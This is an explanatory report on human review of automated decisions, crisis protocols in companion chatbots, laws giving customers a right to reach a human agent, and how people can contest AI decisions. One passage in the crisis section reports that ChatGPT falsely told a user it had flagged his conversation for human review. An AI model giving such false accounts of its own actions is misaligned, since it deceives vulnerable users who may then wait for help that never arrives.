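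Some of Green's strongest evidence concerns harmful overrides by American judges, who often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Green argues that governments, rather than letting algorithms decide alone, should require an agency to justify using one, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. If a system needs frequent correction, Green says the agency should improve it or stop using it.

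The same shift of blame could happen at a retailer. Suppose a staff member at Alder & Finch has three minutes and a one-line summary to review the refusal of Denise's request, and upholds it. The company can then say that a person checked the decision, although the company chose the time limit, the summary and the faulty search.

The reply is that these are failures of design, and that better review adds value. People caught about four in five of the errors they could check against a table in front of them, and they did better than the AI on statements where its confidence was low. Recchia and colleagues also summarize a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Green also cites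 an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

There is less evidence from everyday work. In the hospital trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show how many errors they would have caught.

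Green's criticism is convincing against rules that require a reviewer but set no minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It is weaker against a company that measures how many errors its reviewers catch and gives them information the system lacked, such as the rule on faulty goods that Robin's search missed.

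## Responding to crises in companion conversations

Some people who want to die tell a companion before they tell anyone else. A crisis protocol is the plan a company follows when this happens. A full protocol has six steps: detecting the statement, changing the companion's reply, referring the user to a helpline, passing the case to trained staff, alerting a relative or the emergency services, and reviewing the case afterwards. All 12 American states with companion laws require at least detection and referral.

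Crises are rare enough in companion conversations that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. False alarms matter little in the early steps of a response, because showing someone an unneeded helpline number does almost no harm. Telling a parent or calling the police by mistake can do a great deal of harm.

### From the message to the phone call

Suppose a user writes to Milo, the fictional companion, that her family would be better off without her. A filter that looks for words such as "suicide" would miss this, and might flag someone who complains that his commute is killing him. A company can instead use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to judge the message in context, which may come from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier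 warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

After a warning, the software can change Milo's reply by adding instructions to the prompt or switching to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

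The reply must also be truthful about what happens next. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT repeatedly told one user it had marked his conversation for human review when it had not. Someone in danger who believes such a claim may wait for help that isn't coming.

Milo then refers the user to a helpline, usually the national crisis line, 988, if she is in the United States. It is less clear whether Milo should keep talking. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a proposed "crisis interruption pause", in which the companion stops replying to break the user's train of thought and encourage her to seek human support. A user who has just confided in Milo might take its silence as a rejection.

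OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature shows how the later steps can work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a brief message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the chat.

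Trusted Contact helps only people who set it up before they need it, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may struggle with the setup.

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people. In 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

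### Why most alerts are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 weekly users, 0.15% of whom show such signs, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
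|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No explicit signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only 1,350 of its 11,335 alerts (about 12%) are correct. False alarms outnumber real cases because the group without signs is much larger.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to about 57%, if the detector still caught as many real cases. It would usually catch fewer, because a stricter threshold also excludes some people in danger. A second check would also miss some of them. If it confirmed 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, about 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the platform would miss 285 people in danger instead of 150.

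Missed cases are very hard to find afterwards. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 unflagged users to find one of the 150, so random sampling, which works for refunds, is slow and intrusive here. A company can instead review conversations that scored just below the threshold and cases that relatives report.

Staff could not read every alert on the largest platforms. At three minutes each, 11,335 alerts would take 567 hours to read, a week's work for about 14 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT has over 1 billion weekly users, so OpenAI would need more than 14,000 reviewers if it used the same detector. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

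The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that it could change significantly as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement have large effects when cases are so rare. The figure also covers only explicit signs, so it may exclude people like Milo's user, who only hinted. Newer figures are scarce. NPR's September 2026 estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT still relied on OpenAI's data from the previous autumn.

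A companion that attracts lonely people may have a higher rate of users in crisis. At a rate of 1.5%, about 58% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Each company therefore needs to estimate the rate among its own users. It also needs a different threshold for each type of response. Milo could show a helpline number to all 11,335 people flagged, but if it also alerted a relative of each one, almost 10,000 families would get a false alarm every week.

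### What the twelve states require

State laws usually make a crisis protocol a condition of offering a companion at all. Several extend it beyond suicide and self-harm to other dangers, such as eating disorders and violence to others. Tobey and colleagues found further differences:

| State | Notable crisis requirements |
|---|---|
| Colorado and Georgia | Escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe signs |
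| Oregon | The same, plus further intervention based on "clinical best practices and expertise" if a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after a referral |
| Hawaii | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| California | A published protocol, annual reports to the state from July 2027, and extra rules for children |
| New York | Detection and referral, with no duty to report to the state |

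Escalation under these laws does not always require a person to take over. Oregon's law allows the AI itself to provide the further intervention if the company uses clinical expertise to design it. The California proposal for a pause would have gone further by having a human moderator review each credible statement of intent to harm and decide what to do.

New York can fine a company up to $15,000 a day for a violation, and the money helps fund suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. But none of the requirements that Tobey and colleagues describe sets a minimum share of cases that a company must detect or a maximum response time, so a company with a poor detector could still have a protocol that meets the letter of the law.

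California's reports will not reveal such a detector's errors either. The state's first companion law, SB 243, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 1, 2027. Each report gives the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service, along with its protocols for handling suicidal statements (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). If a platform like the one in the example referred everyone it flagged, it would report 11,335 referrals for that week. The state could not tell from this number that only 1,350 of the referrals were correct, or that the detector had missed 150 people.

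### When a California company must tell a parent

SB 1119, California's law on companions and children, adds a stricter protocol for users under 18, starting July 1, 2027. An earlier version, summarized in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required companies to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours of signs of a "substantial risk" of harm to the child.

The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, gives companies more choice. If a company determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to reach 988 or a similar helpline directly, or do both. The first option does not apply if notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child. A company that chooses it must notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child that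 it is doing so.

A company can therefore comply without telling any parent, even when the accounts are linked and the parent poses no danger. The duty also begins only once the company determines a threat exists, so a company with a weak detector will seldom have to act.

If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the companion, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, as it must after an earlier warning to a parent. Families and courts can use these records to see what the companion said, which matters in the lawsuits that have followed some deaths.

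### Crisis tests of current chatbots

OpenAI's own tests show progress on explicit crises. In October 2025, it reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Software graded the responses. When mental health clinicians rated answers, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score depends partly on whose judgment the software's grading reflects.

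OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. This weakening fits the drift that Lu and colleagues found in emotional conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations where the risk of suicide or self-harm became clear only gradually. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it can't have been higher than two-thirds before. These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations would be lower. But a platform that tested only explicit statements would have missed this weakness. Common Sense Media (2025) also found that several chatbots it tested missed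 "breadcrumbs", or signs of a crisis spread over several messages, and were distracted by tangential details.

The most detailed independent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August for users aged 13 to 17. Psychiatrists decided in advance which messages warranted a crisis referral, and ChatGPT failed to give a referral in more than a quarter of those cases.

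The institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four teenagers in crisis. They explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

OpenAI objected that parents' and teenagers' accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The delay could therefore explain the missing alerts only for the more recently linked accounts.

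Four alerts did arrive during the institute's wider testing, on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Of the two alerts before the August launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. This is plausible, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new accounts were free, so the test cannot separate the effect of account history from that of paid status.

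Mental health apps made for teenagers did much better in the institute's other tests, where an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Their users are probably more likely to be in crisis than ChatGPT's, so a larger share of their alerts should be correct, which makes a call easier to justify. A general assistant that called as readily would need a stricter detector to avoid alarming many more families by mistake.

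The institute tested only ChatGPT, so its results do not show how a romantic companion would respond. Some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates, although it says it keeps full editorial control.

### Safety, privacy and the people who get the alert

Staff have to read intimate material to judge a case. A former member of the OpenAI team told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the work felt like reading people's diaries for a living. In the worked example, 88% of the people whose conversations staff would read had shown no explicit signs of suicidal intent. A company can restrict who reads flagged conversations and hide users' names at first. Showing reviewers only the flagged sentence would also protect privacy, but it would make their judgments less accurate, because "I can't do this anymore" could express suicidal thoughts or frustration with a spreadsheet.

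Users may also stop confiding if they know that somebody may read their messages. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts before she died. If she had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might have told nobody. But telling ChatGPT did not bring her help from anyone close to her. One death cannot show whether, across millions of users, alerts would do more to bring help or to deter people from confiding.

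Therapists face the same conflict, and usually explain at the start when they would break a confidence. SB 1119 similarly requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may get an alert. This is fair to the child, but a child who wants to avoid an alert also learns what not to say. Trusted Contact handles this problem better for adults, because the user chooses the contact and can remove them at any time.

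A false alarm can do harm. A teenager who was writing a sad story may face a frightened parent or lose access to a phone. OpenAI's alerts leave out the conversation, which protects the teenager's privacy but makes it harder for the parent to tell a real crisis from a mistake. The alerts in the institute's tests also left out the time of the conversation. Adding the time would reveal little and would help a parent decide how urgently to act.

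Alerting a parent can put a child at risk if the parent is abusive. One of the institute's four fictional teenagers, a 14-year-old girl, lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if he found out. Not alerting him could have been the right response in her case, though not in the other three. SB 1119's exception for serious harm helps only if the company recognizes the danger, which a child may never have mentioned. Before sending an alert, reviewers therefore need to look for signs that the child is afraid of the parent.

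The exception also does not cover the notice a company must give after a child has seriously self-harmed. The law requires that notice whenever practicable, even if the child has told the companion that a parent is violent. Companies could reduce the risk by letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to receive the earlier alerts. Some parents would object to someone else hearing first, but a child who fears a parent would have another adult to turn to.

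## The right to reach a human agent

Laws in California, Spain and the European Union give some customers the right to reach a person when software is handling their request. Under California's AB 1609, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, large companies are expected to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of being asked, or to book a call within one business day. These laws do much less to ensure that the person who answers can change the software's decision.

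### How a handoff works

A handoff moves a conversation from the AI to a member of staff. This section covers handoffs that the customer starts, rather than escalations that software triggers when a case looks difficult.

The software first has to recognize that a customer is asking for a person. The word "agent" is easy to catch, but Denise might write "can somebody please just look at this?", which Robin could take as a request to check the order again. A button that stays on the screen avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. For phone agents, testers can collect the ways real callers ask for a person and count how many the software misses.

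Denise then joins a queue. Suppose Alder & Finch has ten staff who each spend ten minutes on a customer, so together they help 60 people an hour. If 75 people an hour start asking, the queue grows by one person every four minutes. Someone who joins after 20 minutes waits about five minutes, and someone who joins after an hour waits about 15. With demand only a quarter above capacity, the retailer will therefore exceed a 15-minute limit after about an hour unless it adds staff or offers to call people back.

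The staff member also needs the full transcript, because a summary by Robin would probably repeat its mistake and describe only a late return. With the transcript, Denise doesn't have to type everything again.

Identity checks can cancel out much of the time saved. Denise has already logged in to the website, but her login may not carry over if she is transferred to a phone line. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, notes that verifying a caller can require uploaded documents and follow-up messages. Letting staff take over inside the same chat avoids a second check in simple cases. It would not help a caller who claims to be a dead pension customer's executor, since the company must still confirm the death and the caller's legal authority.

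Finally, the person who answers may be unable to resolve the issue. A new employee may need a supervisor, which puts the customer in a second queue, and a contractor may be allowed only to explain the policy. A company that measures only how long customers wait to reach a person will miss both problems.

According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to human agents into their AI customer-service products. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which removes one reason for a retailer to keep customers talking to the AI.

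### What AB 1609 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) quotes his hope that people would spend "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots".

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. It protects customers whose account address is in California. Alder & Finch, the retailer in the earlier examples, handles 10,000 refunds a day, so it would probably be large enough to be covered.

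The company must let customers ask for a person during its regular business hours, on every platform where it offers customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific time within one business day when a person will get in touch. A customer who asks on Friday afternoon may therefore have to wait until Monday. Pharmacies can instead return a phone call within one business hour.

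After the customer reaches someone, the company must make a good-faith effort to keep any further wait to 15 minutes and the total wait, including queues for a more senior person, to one hour.

AB 1609 also forbids companies from presenting their chatbots as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, in the same medium as the conversation. Laws on companion chatbots mostly exempt business chatbots, so this rule covers large companies' chatbots that those laws leave out. Alder & Finch would have to tell Denise that Robin, with its human first name, is an AI.

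The exemptions are broad and cover hospitals' communications about care, appointments and bills, as well as credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and telecom and water services that comply with the state's service rules. The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A company that has no phone service on January 1 need not start one if customers can promptly reach a person another way.

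The law also excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later. Under this exclusion, companies clearly don't owe the duty to free users, and a company might argue that it doesn't owe it to paying subscribers either. Many companion apps and general assistants have a free version, so the law may do little to help their users reach a human.

Only a public prosecutor can enforce AB 1609, and customers get no new right to sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each subsequent one, although PYMNTS mentions only the lower figure. The statute does not specify how to count violations. If each failed handoff counted as a violation, 100 of them could cost a company $995,000.

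Proving a violation will be difficult. A company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. It also has a defense if circumstances beyond its control, such as a telecom outage, prevented it from complying. A 40-minute wait is therefore not necessarily a violation. The prosecutor would have to show that the company's staffing and systems were unreasonable, and one customer's experience would be little evidence of that.

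### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill was much stricter when it was introduced. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), an announcement from Zbur's office, promised a live representative within five minutes. The table compares the March 2026 version with the law.

| | March 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
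| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | Good-faith effort: one hour |
| Phone service | Required | Not required of companies that have none |
| Process for complaints about failing to reach a person | Required | None |
| Highest penalty | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice | $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one |

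The sponsor was District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer service staff. In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the union argues that automated systems leave people in loops of scripted answers, and that failing to reach help can put their health or employment at risk. The union also wanted to slow AI's replacement of its members, which is a separate goal from good service. If AI agents became better than people at settling refunds, a rule requiring human staff would still protect jobs but might do little for customers.

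CalChamber called the five- and ten-minute limits "nonstarters". It argued that staff watching a clock would rush, make mistakes and take risks with customers' data, and that a company might need hundreds of extra workers to run phone lines. It defended callbacks as a way to spare people long waits, but wanted flexibility about when they happened. The coalition had a point about the original limit, which Alder & Finch would have broken 20 minutes into a modest surge in its queue. The same example gives less support to the claim that any deadline is infeasible, because a callback can move the work to a quieter hour.

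In April, legislators raised the limit to 15 minutes, added the good-faith standard and let customers choose an appointment instead of waiting. Later versions let companies meet the deadline by offering an appointment within one business day, and added more exemptions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), InternetWorks, a trade group for online companies, still objected that offering a chatbot even to a few users could trigger costly duties towards everyone and so discourage helpful AI. The enacted text largely avoids that problem because it covers large companies whether or not they use a chatbot, so Alder & Finch would still have to provide a person if it withdrew Robin.

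The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the bill did not require companies to record or report their response times, so the attorney general would have to build a case from complaints alone. The final law still does not require these records, and it no longer requires a complaint process.

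Reason Foundation preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or by software. This would favor a good AI agent over a useless human one, but it would need a definition of "resolved" that excludes customers who gave up. Response times are a cruder measure but much easier to check.

Customers lost some smaller protections as the bill changed. The April version would have required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone. The June version still required a "clear and conspicuous" way to ask for a person. The enacted version requires only a "simple" one, and a company can comply by responding to commonly understood commands. Robin could therefore meet the rule without showing a button, as long as it recognized requests from customers who thought to ask.

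### Buying financial services from a chatbot

The European Union has a narrower right for people buying financial services at a distance. Under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023), known as Directive 2023/2673, a consumer using a company's online tools can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract. The human agent must use the same language as the information the company must provide before the sale. The preamble adds that this help should be free and available during business hours.

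The right is meant to ensure that consumers understand what they are buying. If a bank's AI adviser explains a savings product and the customer still doesn't understand the penalty for withdrawing money early, a member of staff must be available to explain it. The company has the burden of proving that it gave an adequate explanation, so a record of the conversation is valuable.

After the contract begins, the right applies only in "justified cases". The preamble's examples are renewals, major difficulties and a need for further explanation of the terms. The directive sets no maximum waiting time, while California's is 15 minutes.

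The right also does not cover every financial product. If another EU law already has rules on explaining a product, only those rules apply, unless that law provides otherwise. The preamble lists the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance. An automated adviser that recommends funds may therefore fall outside the right, even though the preamble mentions chatbots and "roboadvice". Inside Privacy notes that the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to human intervention.

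Member states had to publish national laws implementing the directive by December 19, 2025 and apply them from June 19, 2026. Some governments were late. On June 19, the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published its measures.

No general EU rule extends this right to refunds or flight bookings. The European Commission found that gap in a review of consumer law, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). The planned Digital Fairness Act could close it, but in June 2025 it was unclear whether the Commission would include such a right. The European consumer federation BEUC (2023) had already called for "a right to a human interlocutor".

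### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain has gone further than the EU requires. Its Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) covers providers of basic services, such as electricity and passenger transport, and other consumer businesses that have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million in assets. The law would therefore cover many companies far too small to fall under AB 1609. Banks and telecom companies follow their own sector's rules first.

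A company cannot use automated systems as its only form of customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and the company must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average". This wording awkwardly combines a percentage with an average, and could allow some very long waits. The company also must not cut off a customer because the wait is too long.

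If the first person doesn't help, the customer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call or chat. If the company can't transfer the customer within three minutes, it may get back to them later that working day. Staff and the people who design and manage the automated systems need suitable training. Each complaint gets a reference, so the customer can follow it without starting again.

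Spain also makes companies prove that they complied, which avoids the weakness that Reason Foundation found in California's bill. A company without reliable records of its response times would struggle to prove it.

The law came into force on December 28, 2025. According to KPMG (2026), companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt their services, but the law's preamble mentions a period of six months.

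### Do customers want a person, and does it help?

Surveys suggest that most people want to be able to reach a human agent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a white paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred talking to a human, 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem, and only 35% thought chatbots solved problems effectively. The committee dates the paper to 2024, so many respondents were probably thinking of much weaker chatbots than today's.

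Preferences also depend on the wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. But only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or more. If people behave as they say, most would give up before California's 15 minutes ran out.

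OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposite view in 2025. The committee quotes him describing AI customer service as so capable that "it does not make mistakes". The customer-service simulations described above, which were run later, do not support that claim. Even models that nearly always reached the right decision often failed to complete the necessary steps, including referrals to a manager.

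There is much less evidence on whether reaching a person leads to a better result. Neither survey tracked which customers got their money back. Comparing those who asked for a person with those who didn't would be misleading, because people with harder problems are more likely to ask. Alder & Finch could run a fairer test by offering a human agent to a random half of the customers Robin refuses, then comparing how many in each half got a correct decision and how many gave up.

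### When the person cannot change the decision

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as an employee, contractor or other representative who provides service or support. It does not require that person to see Robin's log, know the rule on faulty goods or have authority to approve a refund. If Denise reached someone in four minutes who only repeated the 30-day rule, Alder & Finch would still have met the deadline.

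Spain's right to a supervisor gives a customer a second chance, but the supervisor may rely on the same summary as the first agent. The EU's right for financial customers concerns explanation, so a bank employee could explain a loan's terms without reconsidering the bank's refusal to lend. BEUC (2026) wants consumers to be able to request human intervention whenever an AI-based decision may significantly affect them, through a company's own channels, a complaints procedure or the courts. This is closer to a right to contest a decision than a right to speak to a person.

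A company can give its staff more power than these laws require. Alder & Finch could let the person who answers approve refunds of up to $200, the same limit as Robin's. Otherwise, Denise would wait in a queue to reach someone with less authority than the software.

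## Contesting an automated decision

A customer who wants to overturn a decision needs to know that the company has made one, why it went against her and what evidence could change it. The reviewer needs the power to change the decision. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Colorado and California provide some of these protections for decisions on things such as loans and jobs, but seldom for refunds. Even a well-designed appeals process corrects few errors by itself, because most people who get a wrong decision never appeal.

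### Denise's appeal, step by step

Denise first needs to be told that she can appeal. Robin might refuse her request by writing that it completely understands and wishes it could do more, which doesn't sound like a decision she can challenge. Alder & Finch's software can attach a fixed message to every refusal, with a reference number, a link for appeals and a deadline.

She also needs reasons specific enough to argue with. "Your request does not meet our policy" is useless to her, but "We accept returns for any reason within 30 days, and you wrote on day 41" lets her reply that the machine is broken. The reason should come from the action log, because the model's own explanation might not match the rule that was applied.

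Denise can use the transcript and her part of the log to check what Robin looked up. She may still miss the error, because she has no way of knowing that the retailer also has a page on faulty goods. The appeal form should therefore let her explain the problem in her own words and attach new evidence, such as a video of the machine failing to heat.

The appeal then goes to a staff member who reads her message, looks up the rules that apply and can pay $180 without anyone's approval. The reply should address her point. She could not tell from "After careful review, our decision stands" whether anyone had considered the fault.

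The retailer should pay her the $180, plus any postage she paid to send the machine back. If its fraud checks count refused claims against a customer, staff should correct her record too. They should also report the search fault and reopen similar cases.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for a similar "credible second look" at AI decisions. Abiri adds that companies should publish short deadlines, that silence should not count as a refusal, and that a public register should show how appeals changed the rules. A private company's internal appeals unit should be separate from the staff who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman or regulator above it.

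Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when they have had a say and received a clear explanation. This makes customer satisfaction an unreliable way to judge appeals, because a courteous process could leave people content with wrong refusals.

### How much evidence an appeal needs

Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed. Two papers from 2026 define it more narrowly, by the information the person gets. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. Revocation here includes a review, a correction or a new run of the procedure.

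Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that should lead a company, by its own standards, to overturn the decision. This is a stricter test than Huang and Grote's, which requires only enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review.

A company should keep these two thresholds separate. Denise's statement that her machine broke is enough to justify a review. If Alder & Finch required proof of an error before reviewing her case, she would have to prove something that only its log and policy pages can show.

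### Learning how to succeed next time

Both papers distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means learning what to change to get a better decision next time. The usual tool for recourse is a counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher."

Robin could truthfully tell Denise that she would have received a refund if she had written by day 30. That might help her the next time she buys a coffee machine, but it treats this refusal as correct. It would help her appeal more to know that she would have received a refund if she had written "defective", because a refund should not depend on her choice of word.

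Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, and the company usually chooses which to disclose. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. An employer that disclosed only the first fact would be telling him how to improve his chances while hiding evidence of discrimination.

Disclosing every relevant counterfactual becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. With *n* yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

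Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would have helped Behm to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have needed to show that his illness lowered the score and had little bearing on the job.

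Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The number is limited because enough answers could reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Huang and Grote leave open how much spending on case workers is tolerable. To catch mistakes in the data, they recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct, which is much cheaper.

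A language model can answer the same request differently by chance, so staff would have to run both versions of Denise's request several times before concluding that the one changed word had affected the answer.

### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues set out four levels of contestability, from strong to weak grounds for overturning a decision. Suppose Omar applies for a loan from a bank that lends only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying. The bank's model puts his chance at 84%, so the bank refuses.

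| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | Omar would in fact have repaid | Important facts that the bank left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Omar's true details put his chance above 90% | Errors in his record, or equally good models that disagree about him |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with details close to Omar's | Some explanations, combined with a sound rule of thumb |
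| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with details close to Omar's, even if the decision is right | Other explanations, combined with a sound rule of thumb |

Let *x* be Omar's true details and *p*(*x*) the true share of people with those details who repay. The bank's threshold, *τ*, is 0.9, so the correct decision on those details is to lend if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. The bank doesn't know *p* and may not have the right *x*, so it uses a model's estimate, *p̂*, based on the details in its records, *x̃*. A refusal is epistemically contestable if *p̂*(*x̃*) ≤ *τ* but *p*(*x*) > *τ*.

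A loan refusal can be correct on the evidence but wrong in fact. For example, an applicant whose every detail points to default might win the lottery and repay. Since nobody can observe repayment in advance, appeals usually have to rely on better evidence about the applicant.

Standard explanations of a model's output cover only the lower two levels. Suppose the bank tells Omar that it would have approved him if his income had been $50 higher. He might object that nearly identical people should get the same answer. If he's right, the model made a mistake, but the mistake may have been approving the person with $50 more. Nearly identical people can also deserve different answers, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

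Another method, LIME, estimates how each detail affects the model's output for people similar to Omar. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the estimated chance of repayment, which sounds absurd. That would suggest some of the model's estimates are inaccurate, but not that correcting them would raise Omar's above 90%. A third method, Anchors, finds a set of details that nearly always produces the same decision. If the model refuses almost everyone with a short credit history, and Omar can show that a high salary ought to be enough for approval, the model is probably wrong about some people who have both, though Omar may not be one of them.

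These explanations can still justify a review. The mistake is to treat them as all that an appeal requires.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the record. If the bank recorded Omar's salary as $40,000 instead of $60,000, and the model approves him with the right figure, the bank can keep the refusal only by doubting its own model. Omar therefore needs to see the details the bank used and find out what result the model would give with the correct ones.

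He can also supply facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more evidence cannot increase the expected number of errors if the decision-maker makes the best possible use of it. Real reviewers don't use evidence perfectly, and the bank may have no model that can weigh a job contract, in which case a person has to judge it. Denise's broken machine is the same kind of evidence, because it changes the correct answer without changing the date of her request.

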